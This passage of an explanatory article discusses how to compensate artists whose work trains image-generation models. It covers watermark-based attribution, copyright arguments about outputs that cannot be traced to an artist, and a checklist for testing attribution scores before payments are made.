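A company can avoid attribution altogether by paying flat shares. Equal shares per artist are easy to explain but encourage fake accounts, and equal shares per image reward quantity. Another option is to pay an artist when a customer names her in the prompt or selects her licensed style. The company can verify these requests from its logs, and the payments reward work that customers demonstrably want. However, artists get nothing when the model uses their work without a customer requesting it.

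Watermarks could provide better evidence than a similarity search. *ProMark* (Asnani, 2024) proposes adding invisible marks to the training images and recovering them from the generated pictures. Two artists might paint similar harbours by coincidence, but a particular artist's watermark is unlikely to appear in a picture that way. Finding it shows that the model learned something from the marked images, but not that the picture would have looked different without them. The company has to add the marks before training, so this can't help artists whose work is already in a finished model.

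### Legal arguments about unattributable pictures

If nobody can trace a generated picture to a particular artist, a company might argue that the picture can't infringe that artist's copyright. In US law, a plaintiff without direct proof of copying usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". They warn that a company could therefore get around copyright protection by collecting enough data.

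The argument seems weak on access because access ordinarily means a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work, and a company that downloaded a painting plainly had one. Evidence about outputs also can't settle whether the company was allowed to copy the painting for training, which is a separate question from whether a later picture infringes.

Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, goes further than Dai and Gifford's study by calling the outputs completely unattributable. Dai and Gifford qualify their title with "often" and make an exception for memorised copies, which are the cases most likely to end up in court.

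Gifford told Gordon that the results raise questions about fair use, whether the outputs can be copyrighted, and how authors get paid. He thinks companies should change their models so that they can show they aren't making derivatives of individual works. Paul Melcher objects in Kaptur that this treats an untraceable model as a compliance achievement and makes scale a legal defense.

Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, gives an example of how a company might defend itself in court. A model trained without any of David Hockney's works might still produce something close to his painting *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other traces of it, and the company could argue that it hadn't infringed his copyright. Dai called it ironic that, if training on people's data is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing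 the output is."

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Gordon that a working attribution method would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. If attribution fails for the models that matter, he expects courts to need other ways of assessing copying. CLIP similarity can't distinguish copying from coincidence, because it is high in both cases.

Melcher advises artists to rely less on side-by-side comparisons and more on evidence that generated images have lowered the price of their work. Two federal judges in California disagreed in June 2025 about whether such harm counts against fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the argument, holding that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that this kind of market harm will often decide whether a use is fair, but he ruled for Meta because the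 plaintiffs hadn't shown it. If the argument succeeds, it would seem to support flat payments better than individual ones, since large numbers of cheap pictures harm illustrators whether or not any picture resembles their work.

### Checks before paying on a score

A company or collecting society could run most of these checks before it pays anyone, and only one of them requires retraining.

1. Write into the contract whether the money is for resemblance, influence or contribution to quality. A scheme that pays for resemblance should compare its scores with human judgements, and can skip the next two checks.
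2. Leave a random 10% of the licensed images out of training, then score them with the rest. If they would earn about 10% of the money, the score can't distinguish images the model learned from and images it never saw. Passing this check doesn't prove that the shares are right.
3. Retrain a smaller model on subsets of contributors and check that the scores have a higher LDS than shuffled scores do, using the company's own quality metric.
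4. Recalculate every payment with another reasonable encoder, aggregation rule and starting point for the scale. Ruth's pay was $250 or $125 depending on the starting point alone. If an artist's pay varies that much, the company shouldn't present any one figure as her measured share.
5. Try to cheat. Add duplicate accounts, crops and imitations of popular outputs to a test copy of the catalogue, and measure how much money they attract.
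6. Keep a signed list of the training images and their owners, made before training starts, and group copies of the same work. Melcher argues that no forensic tool can recover this record from a finished model.
7. Have someone with no stake in the shares calculate them, and let contributors see and challenge the scores of their own images.
8. Limit how much depends on the score until it has passed. If the company divides $800 equally and only $200 by score, Ruth gets $317 with mean similarity and $367 with the Shapley value. The choice of method then costs her $50 instead of $250.
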